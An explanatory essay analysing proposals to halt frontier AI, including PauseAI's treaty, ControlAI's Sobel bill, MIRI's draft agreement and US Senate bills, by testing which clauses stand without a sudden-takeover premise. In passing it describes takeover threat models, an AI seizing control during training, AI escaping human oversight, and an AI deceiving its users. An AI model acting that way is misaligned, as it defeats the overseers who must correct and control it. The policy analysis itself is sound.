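# Rationales for halting frontier AI that do not depend on sudden takeover

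## What a halt is and what premises it needs

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A halt is any pause, moratorium or prohibition that stops some part of the work on these models, whereas regulation lets the work continue under set terms. The first call for a halt to reach a wide public was a 2023 open letter, whose signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training their strongest systems for six months. By the end of 2026, legislators, trade unions, human rights groups and people inside the AI companies were calling for halts.

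Their reasons differ. In September 2026 a group of civil society organisations asked for a global moratorium. Their joint statement, reproduced in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), lists mostly harms they already see: mass fraud, surveillance, lost entry-level jobs, and wealth and power in few hands. In *We Must Keep Humans in Control*, Weingarten (2026), president of the American Federation of Teachers, a US union, called for a pause. She worries about AI escaping human oversight, but also about companies racing ahead without the public's consent and with little regard for workers. According to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*, Senator Sanders, who sponsored two of the American bills, told the Senate in December that AI threatens jobs, privacy, children and democracy, and called the future of the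 human race the bigger worry.

Most of the public argument was about that bigger worry. The Straits Times' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* describes a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, which makes Claude, out of fear that the technology could escape human control, and a colleague who stayed but put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'* summarises an essay by the journalist Stephen Witt, who wrote that recent incidents of misbehaving AI had convinced him and many people in the industry that the world needs a pause.

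The most familiar fear is sudden takeover, in which an AI system rapidly becomes more capable and seizes control from humans within days to months, against their will. This scenario usually starts with recursive self-improvement, where AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors, until the people in charge can no longer follow. Other harms lack one or more of these elements. If a terrorist makes a pathogen with a model's help, or a president uses AI to stay in office for life, the plan is a human's. Two states might go to war over who leads in AI even if every model does exactly what its operators ask. Under gradual disempowerment, people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as AI takes over their roles, without any seizure of control.

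If someone thinks sudden takeover is very unlikely, or has no settled view on it, what reason, if any, do they still have to support a halt?

### Training, release and computation

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these weights. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes pre-training as the stage in which a company runs the model over a dataset so that it acquires its basic abilities. This stage takes the most money and time. Smaller rounds of training follow, including fine-tuning, which adapts the model to particular tasks or teaches it to refuse certain requests. The finished weights are stored in a file on the company's machines. Staff can use the model immediately, for instance in research for the next model, long before anyone outside has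 access.

Release is a separate step. The company usually keeps the weights and lets customers send requests over the internet, so it can monitor use, block some requests and withdraw the model. A company that publishes the weights gives up this control. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weights model, remove its safeguards and share it, and nobody can recall the copies.

Lawmakers who want to restrict training must define which training runs they mean before the models exist and can be tested. They usually do this with a computation threshold, a limit on the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced companion bills in September 2026 to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The House version generally sets the threshold for "advanced" systems at 10²⁵ operations, and a new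 secretary would adjust it every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 317 years to reach that threshold, while ten thousand such chips would take about twelve days. A developer who wants to cross it in a reasonable time therefore needs a large, expensive and fairly visible cluster that inspectors can look for.

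But the count is only a proxy for ability. Engineers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same number of operations, and a small model specialised in a field such as biology could be dangerous well below the threshold.

### Four ways in which halts differ

Halts differ in what they stop, whom they bind, how long they last, and what must be true before they end (the exit condition).

A halt can stop research, training, release, a particular use, or the construction of data centers. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) calls for a halt on one use, asking companies and states to stop supplying AI for the military kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Anthropic announced two halts on 30 November 2026, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* It delayed pre-training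 its next model by at least six weeks, and it will wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using that model in research on more capable ones.

Anthropic bound only itself, while a US statute would bind anyone within reach of US law. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, goes furthest by describing a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems. The moratorium would end when the field has justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk. Barnett and Scher think this could take decades.

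Three well-known proposals show how widely halts can differ. The first is the 2023 letter, which the sponsors of the later data center bill quote in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026). The second is the ban on superintelligence that Sanders and Casar propose alongside a temporary pause on other advanced AI in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The third is the data center bill, which Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026. LegisLetter's *S. 4214* (2026) summarises its terms.

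| | Six-month training pause (2023 letter) | Superintelligence ban (2026 bill) | Data center moratorium (2026 bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stops | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development and deployment of superintelligence | Construction and upgrading of AI data centers |
| Whom it binds | All AI laboratories, by consent or else by government order | Any person or entity under US law | Anyone who builds such sites in the United States |
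| How long it lasts | At least six months | Permanently | Until Congress passes further legislation |
| Exit condition | None beyond the passing of time | None | National rules on safety, jobs, utility costs, pollution and labor standards |

Sanders sponsors both the data center moratorium and the superintelligence ban, but they would have quite different effects. The moratorium would still let a company train on the machines it already has. The ban, without the pause that accompanies it, would leave every present-day model on the market, so it would not stop any fraud or job loss those models cause.

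A proposal's name is a poor guide to whether it is a halt, or what kind. In October 2025 a large group of scientists and public figures called for a "prohibition" on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. A prohibition in the strict sense has no planned end, so theirs is a moratorium. A demand for strict rules, meanwhile, need not be a call for a halt. Donnelly (2026), writing as secretary of the Australian Council of Trade Unions in *AI tech pioneers' fears of AI beyond human control*, cites much the same warnings as the pause campaigners but asks for licensing. The boundary blurs if the licence requires something no developer can yet deliver, because the rule then stops the activity until the requirement is met.

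### The five premises

Anyone who argues for a halt, on whatever ground, has to defend five claims.

1. Frontier AI threatens a severe harm. "Severe" has to mean severe next to what a halt would cost. Weingarten herself expects medical breakthroughs from AI, and Barnett and Scher list slower benefits among the drawbacks of their own plan.
2. The halted activity increases that harm. If criminals already commit fraud with existing models, a stop to the training of new ones leaves the fraud where it is.
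3. Narrower measures fall short. Tests before release, licences, liability for damage, bans on particular uses and better security for weights all cost less than a halt, and the advocate has to explain why they would not do.
4. The halt can hold without doing equal harm. Developers might move abroad or train in secret, and the ones who keep going might be the least careful. The sponsors of the data center bill before the U.S. Congress quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries slowed down too. Most of the difficulty is in that "if".
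5. The time is worth gaining. Something has to improve in the interval: the science, the law, the defences against attack. Otherwise people get the same harm later, which is worth something but not a great deal.

The claims are joined by "and", so doubts add up quickly. Someone who gives each an 80 percent chance, assuming the ones before it are true, ends with 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, for the whole case. (That can still be enough if the harm is vast and the halt is cheap.)

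Three premises for a halt follow from the belief in sudden takeover: the harm is severe, the halted activity leads to it, and most narrower measures would fail. The harm would be total, so no forgone benefit weighs much against it. It could also happen before release, because a system that can seize control could do so from inside the company during training or internal tests. Training is therefore itself the dangerous activity, and licences for sale come too late. Fines, lawsuits, recalls and new laws after the first disaster would also fail, because they require somebody who is still able to impose them.

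Fear of takeover makes almost any sacrifice for a halt acceptable, but a halt needs other premises too. The fear makes enforcement harder, since a single hidden project could be enough to cause the catastrophe, and it doesn't guarantee that researchers would learn to control such systems in the time they gained. People who share the fear still argue about both points.

An advocate of a halt who doesn't rely on takeover has to defend each premise separately. Earlier labor-saving machines also made societies richer, so an advocate who cites job loss must argue from AI's scale and speed that the harm would be severe. The harm comes when employers use a model, so it isn't obvious why training should stop, and governments can respond with taxes, retraining and insurance instead. Other rationales have different gaps. A pathogen that kills millions is a severe harm, but terrorists can't use a model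 that stays locked on a company's servers, so the advocate must explain why access controls would fail. The usual answers are open weights and theft.

### The premise test

The premise test checks whether, without the assumption that sudden takeover is a live danger, a given clause of a proposal still follows from the remaining grounds. The clause may follow in full, follow only in a narrower form, or not follow at all.

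A hypothetical halt clause might read "no training run above a set amount of computation until safety is proven". If the concern is takeover, every part has an obvious reason. Training is where the danger begins, computation roughly tracks capability, and "safety" means that the system will stay under control. Without that concern, the reasons for each part are less obvious.

The ban on training loses its main support. It regains some if thieves are likely to steal the weights, if a company could use an unreleased model to gain power over everyone else, or if governments will in practice never manage to restrict a profitable model once it exists, so that training is their last chance to act. Each of these is a new factual claim that needs its own evidence, and each might be addressed by a narrower remedy, such as compulsory security standards or outside inspectors in the laboratory.

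The computation threshold still makes sense for any harm that grows with general capability, though it would miss the small biology model.

The exit condition is the weakest part of the clause. It requires safety in the sense of controllability, but a perfectly obedient model could still bring about mass unemployment or a dictatorship. No laboratory test would show that those dangers had passed, so the exit condition would have to be a change in law or institutions, such as limits on who may own the most capable systems. The clause is defensible if it is narrowed to developers who cannot secure or account for what they train and its exit condition is rewritten.

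The premises a proposal needs can differ from what its author believes. Barnett and Scher favor a halt because they regard loss of control as the default outcome of superintelligence. But they first want an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development on demand, and they argue that even people who doubt the alignment problem should want this part of the proposal, as a safeguard against terrorism and geopolitical upheaval.

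The data center bill shows a similar gap. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders) presents it as a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity". *Ocasio-Cortez, Sanders unveil AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Oladimeji, 2026) lists the conditions for lifting it, and most of them concern jobs, shared economic gains, utility bills, the environment and the consent of local communities, none of which depends on a takeover.

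A halt's exit conditions can also fail to address some of the reasons for it. *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (The Nation (Thailand), 2025) reports that the signatories of the October 2025 statement warned of mass unemployment and lost freedom and dignity as well as extinction. Their two exit conditions were scientific consensus that superintelligence is controllable and public buy-in, and only public buy-in gives any protection to a signatory worried about unemployment.

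The wording of a proposal determines which premises it needs but not whether they are true, and different kinds of evidence bear on different premises. Theoretical arguments, such as the one from gradual disempowerment, can set out the steps by which harm might occur without a takeover, but they seldom estimate how likely each step is. Game theory can be used to work out whether rival governments would keep to a halt, given assumptions about what each wants. Experiments measure how much a particular model helped particular people with a harmful task, and their results become outdated as models improve. Employment data can show job losses AI has already caused, if economists can separate its effects from those of interest rates and other influences on hiring. Polls are evidence about consent but reveal little about risk. Past bans, such as those on human cloning, show that some halts have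 held and under what conditions, though those conditions may not resemble AI's. Recent incidents are the most direct evidence of whether problems start during training or later, and so of whether to stop training or only restrict what happens afterwards.

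## Proposals by PauseAI, ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

PauseAI, ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute all campaign against superintelligence, and their written demands are detailed enough to apply the premise test to each clause. Below, a clause "stands" if it still follows from another ground, such as misuse or concentrated power, assuming that ground is sound. The wording alone can't show whether it is.

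### PauseAI's ban on training

PauseAI is a campaign group that started in 2023. It has an organised presence in more than 15 countries, according to *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, where its organisers describe their aim as bringing catastrophic risk, and a pause as the answer, into mainstream debate. In the October 2024 version of its proposal, PauseAI (2024) asks all UN member states to sign a treaty with these terms:

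- An international agency, similar to the one that inspects nuclear sites, approves new training runs above a certain size. PauseAI suggests a billion parameters, meaning individual weights.
- Nobody trains a general system more powerful than GPT-4 unless its safety "can be guaranteed". A system falls under the ban if it has more than 10¹² parameters, takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train, or will probably exceed GPT-4's abilities.
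- The agency approves each release, and only after testers have found no dangerous capabilities.
- Even if a system is safe and controllable, developers may build and deploy it only under strong democratic control.

By February 2025 PauseAI (2025) had revised the text to call the pause "temporary" and to measure ability by a score of 86 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects, instead of by comparison with GPT-4. GPT-4 had scored about 86 percent, so the ceiling hardly moved. In a bigger change, after three summits had produced nothing binding, PauseAI now asked for a faster treaty process that includes the United States and China and that no single country can veto. AI for Less Suffering, an online catalogue of sources, recorded a copy in April 2026 that has the treaty section missing from the 2024 text, which suggests that the later version is the current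 one.

Like the hypothetical clause tested earlier, the training ban loses most of its justification without the fear of takeover. It regains some if the weights are likely to be stolen or their owner is likely to use them to dominate others. But neither danger justifies a ceiling at the level of GPT-4, a 2023 model that others have long since surpassed. The ban is still justified in a narrower form, with the ceiling near systems that could give their owner a decisive advantage.

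The rule requiring testing before release makes sense on grounds of misuse alone, because a model that gives good instructions for making a pathogen is dangerous whatever its own goals are. It wouldn't help with job loss, since testing a model that is merely very good at accounting would find no dangerous capability. PauseAI also exempts narrow AI, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. That is reasonable if the danger is takeover, because a narrow system can't seize control of a country, but much less so if the danger is a pandemic, because the exemption would also cover a specialised model for designing viruses.

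PauseAI would end its pause only once AI is both safe and under democratic control, so the pause would still have a purpose without one of these conditions. Safety here means solving alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. PauseAI adds that if the problem proves unsolvable, nobody should ever train such systems. That permanent ban follows only if nobody could recover from the error of training an AI that pursues the wrong goals. Such an AI can also do harm well short of takeover, for example by deceiving its users, but its developers can then withdraw it and try again.

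PauseAI's democratic condition for lifting a pause doesn't depend on takeover. PauseAI argues that superintelligence would be too powerful for any single company or country, even if it were safe. However, it gives no way to tell when the condition has been met. It cites polls in which most Americans support a pause, but names no parliament, treaty body or vote that could lift one.

### PauseAI's limits on algorithms and chips

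PauseAI expects the cost of training to fall until someone can train a superintelligence for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on consumer hardware. It therefore suggests that governments also consider restricting the publication of algorithms that make training much more efficient, to reduce "the risk of a sudden capability jump". It suggests they consider slowing improvements in computer hardware too, including chip design, lithography (the process that prints circuits onto chips) and quantum computing.

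A sudden jump in AI capabilities could cause harm without a takeover. Even if humans kept full control of the new models, the people who defend hospitals and power grids would have prepared for weaker ones. If a new method lets a small group cheaply train a model that helps make weapons, publishing the method is as irreversible as releasing open weights.

That is a reason to hold back a few specific methods. PauseAI's example is the transformer, the design behind nearly all recent AI progress, but it is hard to see how an official reading the original paper in 2017 could have justified suppressing it without the fear of takeover. The publication limit is therefore justified only in a narrower form.

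The hardware limit isn't justified if the training ban shrinks to a few very large systems. The limit is meant to keep the ban enforceable, since inspectors couldn't find a training run on a home computer. With a narrower ban, the limit would protect much less while still restricting everyone who uses a computer.

PauseAI also lists two measures that would slow AI development indirectly. The first is a ban on training with copyrighted material, which it supports partly to help copyright holders and slow growing inequality. The second would make developers liable for crimes that people commit with their models. Neither proposal depends on the risk of a sudden takeover, though liability would not itself halt development.

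### ControlAI's ban on superintelligence alone

ControlAI, a nonprofit that Andrea Miotti founded and runs, wants to prohibit much less. Its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, aimed to prevent superintelligence for twenty years. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, which Leahy and Alfour wrote for the organisation, proposes banning superintelligence everywhere but regulating and monitoring its "precursors", such as computing power, under international agreements.

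They oppose a ban on new American data centers because companies could build abroad or get more out of the machines they already have. They note that training GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, may originally have cost about $43,000, while an equivalent model now costs about $73 to train. They also regard such a ban as unilateral disarmament, and prefer agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined.

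PauseAI, by contrast, urges individual countries to pause immediately. Leahy and Alfour seem to have the stronger argument. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, includes an estimate that an American pause might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

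In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for "pacing" AI development. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, replied that slowing down "would do nothing" about the threat of extinction. That is true only if superintelligence would be equally deadly whenever it arrived, no matter how people used the extra years. This seems too strong even on his own assumptions, because a slower pace would provide time to negotiate an international ban. Scher and colleagues also fear extinction, but they think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, though it might not be enough.

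The benefits of slowing down are more obvious for other harms. Workers get longer to retrain, software companies get longer to fix security holes, and legislatures can act before a practice becomes entrenched. A slower pace would do less about concentration of power if the same company reached the same position a few years later.

Miotti also promises that the ban would not affect other AI. He writes that ControlAI has shown congressional offices in both parties a draft US bill that would prohibit superintelligence but let AI development for defence and competitiveness continue. This exception is no drawback if takeover is the only concern. But the bill would do almost nothing about fraud or job loss, and the same is true of Sanders and Casar's proposed ban without its accompanying pause.

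Another problem is his definition of superintelligence as swarms of autonomous systems that no human can control. A system that obeyed its owner perfectly wouldn't fit this definition, however powerful it was, so a ban that used it wouldn't stop a company from using such a system against the public. Leahy and Alfour do worry about this case, and warn that AI could help the companies that build it seize power from the American government.

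### The Sobel bill

Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the British Parliament on 8 September 2026. ControlAI had drafted it with support from a parliamentary lawyer, and ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* calls domestic legislation a first step toward an international agreement.

Sobel's own argument was about loss of control. He told Parliament that superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. A guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, makes a similar case in terms of sovereignty, arguing that no state benefits from a technology that nobody can control.

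The definition in the bill is broader than either argument. In the published draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a system is a superintelligence if it could seriously damage British security because it is able to neutralise or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Out-Law quotes nearly identical words from the bill that Sobel introduced. The definition depends on what the system can do, whoever directs it, so it also covers an obedient system that a general or a foreign company could turn against the state. The ban therefore stands without the takeover premise, as a defence against coups. It binds the Crown as well, so ministers couldn't build such a system either. (The Sanders–Casar bill has a similar clause on disempowerment and, according to Office of Senator Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release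 Summary*, another that covers systems matching human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks.)

The draft also regulates three kinds of precursor:

- **Computing power.** The Home Secretary may designate suppliers of AI computing power, who must then record who uses it, how much, and for what purpose as far as they know.
- **Skills.** Developers must take precautions against improving four abilities: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. The precautions include filtering the training data. An ability counts only if the system can exercise it "independently", without meaningful human direction.
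- **Automated AI research.** It is a crime to pursue AI research in which AI systems act largely on their own, without a person approving the aims and methods before each main stage. Individuals face up to life in prison, and companies face a fine of up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

The records of computing power would help to enforce almost any AI law. The skills clause is also still justified, since criminals could use most of the four abilities. However, the word "independently" fits the threat of a rogue AI better than that of a terrorist. The clause might not cover a model that coaches someone through making a pathogen if that person makes all the decisions, so an advocate who worries about misuse would delete the word.

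The ban on automated research is harder to justify without the risk of takeover. The remaining argument is that faster research leaves everyone else less time to adapt, and that the laboratory that automates first may pull far ahead of its rivals. That would justify the requirement that people approve each stage, but hardly a penalty of life imprisonment.

The draft is hard to reconcile with Miotti's assurance that other AI could continue. Under section 7, deliberately improving any of the four abilities counts as helping to develop a superintelligence. On a plain reading, a British intelligence agency would commit an offence if it built an AI system that could break into foreign networks on its own. The exemption Miotti describes is for the American draft, and the British exemption appears to be narrower.

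The draft has no end date or exit condition. Parliament could repeal it, but unless one assumes that superintelligence can never be controlled, an open-ended ban needs some account of what would justify lifting it.

Since the offences cover only activities in the United Kingdom, the ban would have little effect on systems trained in America or China. Limiting those systems would depend largely on the government's duty to seek a global agreement, which includes a ministerial meeting in each half of the year. Sobel wants AI safety to be part of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

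The bill is unlikely to become law. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, and that the government answered that a ban was not the right approach. The government was still considering narrower measures on national security risks, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. Private members' bills seldom pass without government support. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, written before the second reading scheduled for 13 November 2026, predicted that this one would get little further.

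### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's early and long halt

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement led by the United States and China. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of PauseAI's limit, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². No one could keep more than 16 top-end AI chips (together worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities. The agreement would also restrict research that advances toward superintelligence and might last for decades. People could still use existing models.

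Scher and colleagues acknowledge that others may support a halt without fearing misaligned AI, and they list unemployment, war, misuse and police states among the problems it would ease. Barnett and Scher similarly argue in their earlier agenda for the institute that a halt would slow social disruption, giving governments more time to deal with lost jobs and new weapons. But Scher and colleagues think humanity can probably survive these harms. They call a halt the only acceptable answer to takeover and merely "an effective tool" against the rest. Their plan is so demanding mostly because nobody could correct the mistake after a takeover.

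The clearest case is the proposed limit on computation, which is low enough that some models anyone can already download, such as DeepSeek-R1, slightly exceeded it. Scher and colleagues want to stop this early because nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous. With most technologies, people go ahead, watch for harm and then pull back, but that works only if they survive the first serious mistake.

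Their other reason for stopping early is stronger. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as its training, which requires more intrusive monitoring. This is also true of a model that helps terrorists, especially if its weights leak. But this argument supports strict security and a ban on publishing such weights more directly than it supports a ban on all large training runs.

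The case for a long halt also depends on extinction being irreversible. Alignment may be very hard, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could be confident of having solved it, so they prepare for a long wait. They regard even a 10 percent chance of extinction as unacceptable. A 10 percent chance of a harm that people can recover from is a much weaker reason to halt. Suppose society would lose 20 units of benefit by halting, and would otherwise face a 10 percent chance of a disaster that loses 100 units. The expected loss from going ahead is 10 units, so halting is the worse choice. Scher and colleagues do expect leaders to want "at least years" to deal with unemployment, misuse and concentrated power, and they suggest that leaders might add progress on these problems to the conditions for ending the halt. These problems could therefore still justify a halt of some years, but not one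 that lasts decades by default.

The agreement restricts research because the halt is long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, abilities that now require 10²⁴ operations would require only 10²² after about four years, and a developer would no longer need approval to reach them. A short moratorium could work despite some of this progress, but a halt of several decades could not, so the agreement has to restrict the research itself. Scher and colleagues concede that such restrictions are "normally a bad idea". Without the takeover premise there is little reason to restrict AI research in general, though a government might still restrict work on models that design pathogens, for example.

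Takeover isn't the only irreversible outcome, however. Barnett and Scher also fear "lock-in", such as a stable global dictatorship. They compare a halt with three alternatives: a US government race for unilateral control of AI, the present light-touch approach, and a standoff in which countries hold back each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage. Without the column for loss of control, their ratings of the remaining risks look like this:

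| Course | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Low | High | Mid |

The halt still rates as well as or better than every alternative on each risk. It is the only option rated low for risk of war, but two others match it on misuse, and on lock-in it rates no better than the present course. The lock-in rating matters because lock-in is the one risk here that could be as permanent as a takeover. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse the agreement's monitoring powers, though they think the current path carries more risk of authoritarianism. The ratings are the judgement of two people who already favor a halt, and they leave out the benefits a halt would delay.

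The case for the monitoring system is stronger than the case for the halt it would enforce. Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement will be harder to verify later, as AI chips spread and governments build secret facilities. Even people who are undecided about a halt therefore have a reason to start tracking chips now.

### Results of the premise test

| Clause | Stated reason | Result without sudden takeover |
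|---|---|---|
| **PauseAI:** no training above GPT-4 level | Nobody knows how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control | Stands in narrower form: a much higher ceiling |
| Release only after tests | Models may have dangerous capabilities | Stands |
| Democratic control before building | Superintelligence is too powerful for one company or country | Stands, but needs a procedure |
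| No training ever if alignment is unsolvable | Such systems could never be safe | Falls |
| Limits on publishing algorithms | Risk of a sudden capability jump | Stands in narrower form: specific dangerous methods |
| Limits on hardware | Consumer machines might train a superintelligence | Falls |
| **ControlAI:** ban on superintelligence | No human could control it | Stands under the Sobel bill's definition; falls under Miotti's |
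| Carve-out for other AI | Defence, science and competitiveness need it | Stands in narrower form: it exempts the causes of most other harms |
| Precautions on four skills (Sobel bill) | Progress in them indicates that superintelligence is near | Stands, but "independently" should go |
| Ban on automated AI research (Sobel bill) | It makes superintelligence more likely | Stands in narrower form: human approval of each stage |
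| **Machine Intelligence Research Institute:** no training above 10²⁴ operations | Dangerous scale is unpredictable, and use is harder to police than training | Stands in narrower form: security and no open weights for dangerous models |
| Restrictions on AI research | Better algorithms would defeat the computation limit | Falls, except for specific dangerous fields |
| Halt of up to several decades | Alignment may take that long, and a mistake would be final | Stands in narrower form: some years, with social and political exit conditions |
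| Tracking of AI chips | Rivals don't trust each other, and delay makes checks harder | Stands |

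## Bills and coalition statements that call for a halt

PauseAI, ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute all base their proposals on the fear of superintelligence. Senators and organisers of open letters need support from people with quite different concerns, so their bills and statements tend to give many reasons for one demand. The conditions for lifting the halt are the best guide to which of those concerns it would actually address.

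### The data center moratorium

Sanders introduced S. 4214, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), on 25 March 2026. It would stop anyone in the United States from building or upgrading an AI data center until Congress passes certain laws. A site counts as an AI data center if it meets either of two tests:

- Its operator uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill leaves undefined.
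- It can draw more than 20 megawatts, and it either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or cools its hardware with liquid.

With the hardware test, inspectors do not need to find out what software a company runs. The test would also cover a scientific supercomputer of that size, even one that never ran an AI model.

Companies would also have to stop work on half-finished sites, since construction may not "commence or proceed". The bill doesn't define "upgrading". A company can add a great deal of computing power by putting newer chips into an old building, so the moratorium would hold back training much more if that counts as upgrading.

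To end the moratorium, Congress would have to pass laws that ensure all of the following, and one of those laws would have to lift the moratorium expressly:

- Federal officials review and approve AI products before release, so that the products are safe and effective and don't threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Workers benefit from AI's economic gains. Government policies prevent job displacement, and the American public shares the wealth that AI companies generate.
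- Each new data center meets five conditions. It doesn't raise consumers' utility bills, it doesn't harm the environment or worsen climate change, the affected communities can approve or reject it, it receives no government subsidy, and it creates union jobs with strong labor standards.

The sponsors raise extinction in the bill's findings, where they quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, who puts the chance that AI will "wipe us out" at 10 to 20 percent. But six of the ten items in their opening list of warnings are about jobs, and none of the conditions for ending the halt requires anyone to solve alignment. "The future of humanity" is only one of the things the review should protect. The review also comes just before release, too late to stop a takeover during training.

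Almost all of the case for the moratorium on data center construction therefore holds without the premise of a sudden takeover, and the moratorium addresses other fears better than that one. Construction itself causes the higher electricity bills and the pollution, so stopping it is a direct remedy, and some communities have imposed local halts on the same grounds. The link to jobs is looser, because employers could go on replacing workers with AI that runs in existing data centers. The moratorium would only limit how much more AI they could use.

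The halt would address jobs and wealth mostly by putting pressure on companies. Noor reports in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that the sponsors want to gain time for strong federal rules. Companies lose nothing when Congress delays if they can build freely, but under a moratorium they would have a reason to want worker protections passed quickly.

A Congress willing to pass the moratorium could probably pass the protections directly. An advocate can reply that legislators can halt construction with a bill of a few pages, whereas rules on job displacement might take years to write. That seems right, but the halt could then last for years, and nobody has shown that a law can prevent job displacement at all. A later Congress could also repeal the moratorium without meeting any of its conditions, because no Congress can bind its successors.

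The bill also addresses the objection that developers would move abroad. It would require the Secretary of Commerce to block exports of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for large-scale training and deployment, to any country without comparable laws. Probably no country has such a package of laws now, so the ban would cut off nearly every foreign customer from the start, though it wouldn't affect chips that China makes for itself. Concern about jobs is a reason for the ban, because an American employer could replace its staff with AI that runs in Ireland, but concern about utility bills isn't, since a data center there has no effect on American bills.

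The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction* reported that Ocasio-Cortez planned a companion bill in the House. Neither has become law. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

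### The superintelligence ban and the pause that accompanies it

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Some accounts, including one by MeriTalk, give 3 September as the date of introduction, but that day Sen. Bernie Sanders's office called the bill "forthcoming" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the sponsors had not released the full text, and Forkast reported that the bill had no number or committee. The sponsors' 23 September release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, contains the words "today introduced".

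The superintelligence ban proposed by Casar and Sanders would be permanent, but the accompanying pause on other advanced AI would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is running and has set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Developers would then have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

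The sponsors narrowed the ban between announcing the bill and introducing it. The summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September defined a superintelligence as a system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. By 23 September, the definition required a system to exceed human performance across most domains. A model as good as a typical office worker at many tasks might have fallen under the earlier definition but not the later one. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, for instance by overthrowing the federal government.

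Casar justified the ban by saying that superintelligence could kill countless people if "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI". If human misuse were the only concern, the obvious response would be to keep the technology from dangerous people, not to ban it for everyone. The sponsors compare the ban's penalties, which include up to 20 years in prison, with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Since nuclear weapons have no aims of their own, the comparison shows that fear of human misuse can justify severe criminal penalties. But the governments that punish private bomb-makers keep nuclear weapons themselves. To justify a universal ban on the basis of human misuse alone, an advocate must also argue either that nobody can be trusted with superintelligence or that nobody can protect it from theft.

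The claim that nobody can be trusted supports the clause on disempowering humanity only if the ban also binds the government, as the Sobel bill does. According to the American sponsors' summary, their bill prohibits any "person or entity" from developing superintelligence, but American courts usually presume that "person" in a statute excludes the government. Unless the bill names federal agencies, a president might still be able to build the kind of system the clause is meant to prevent.

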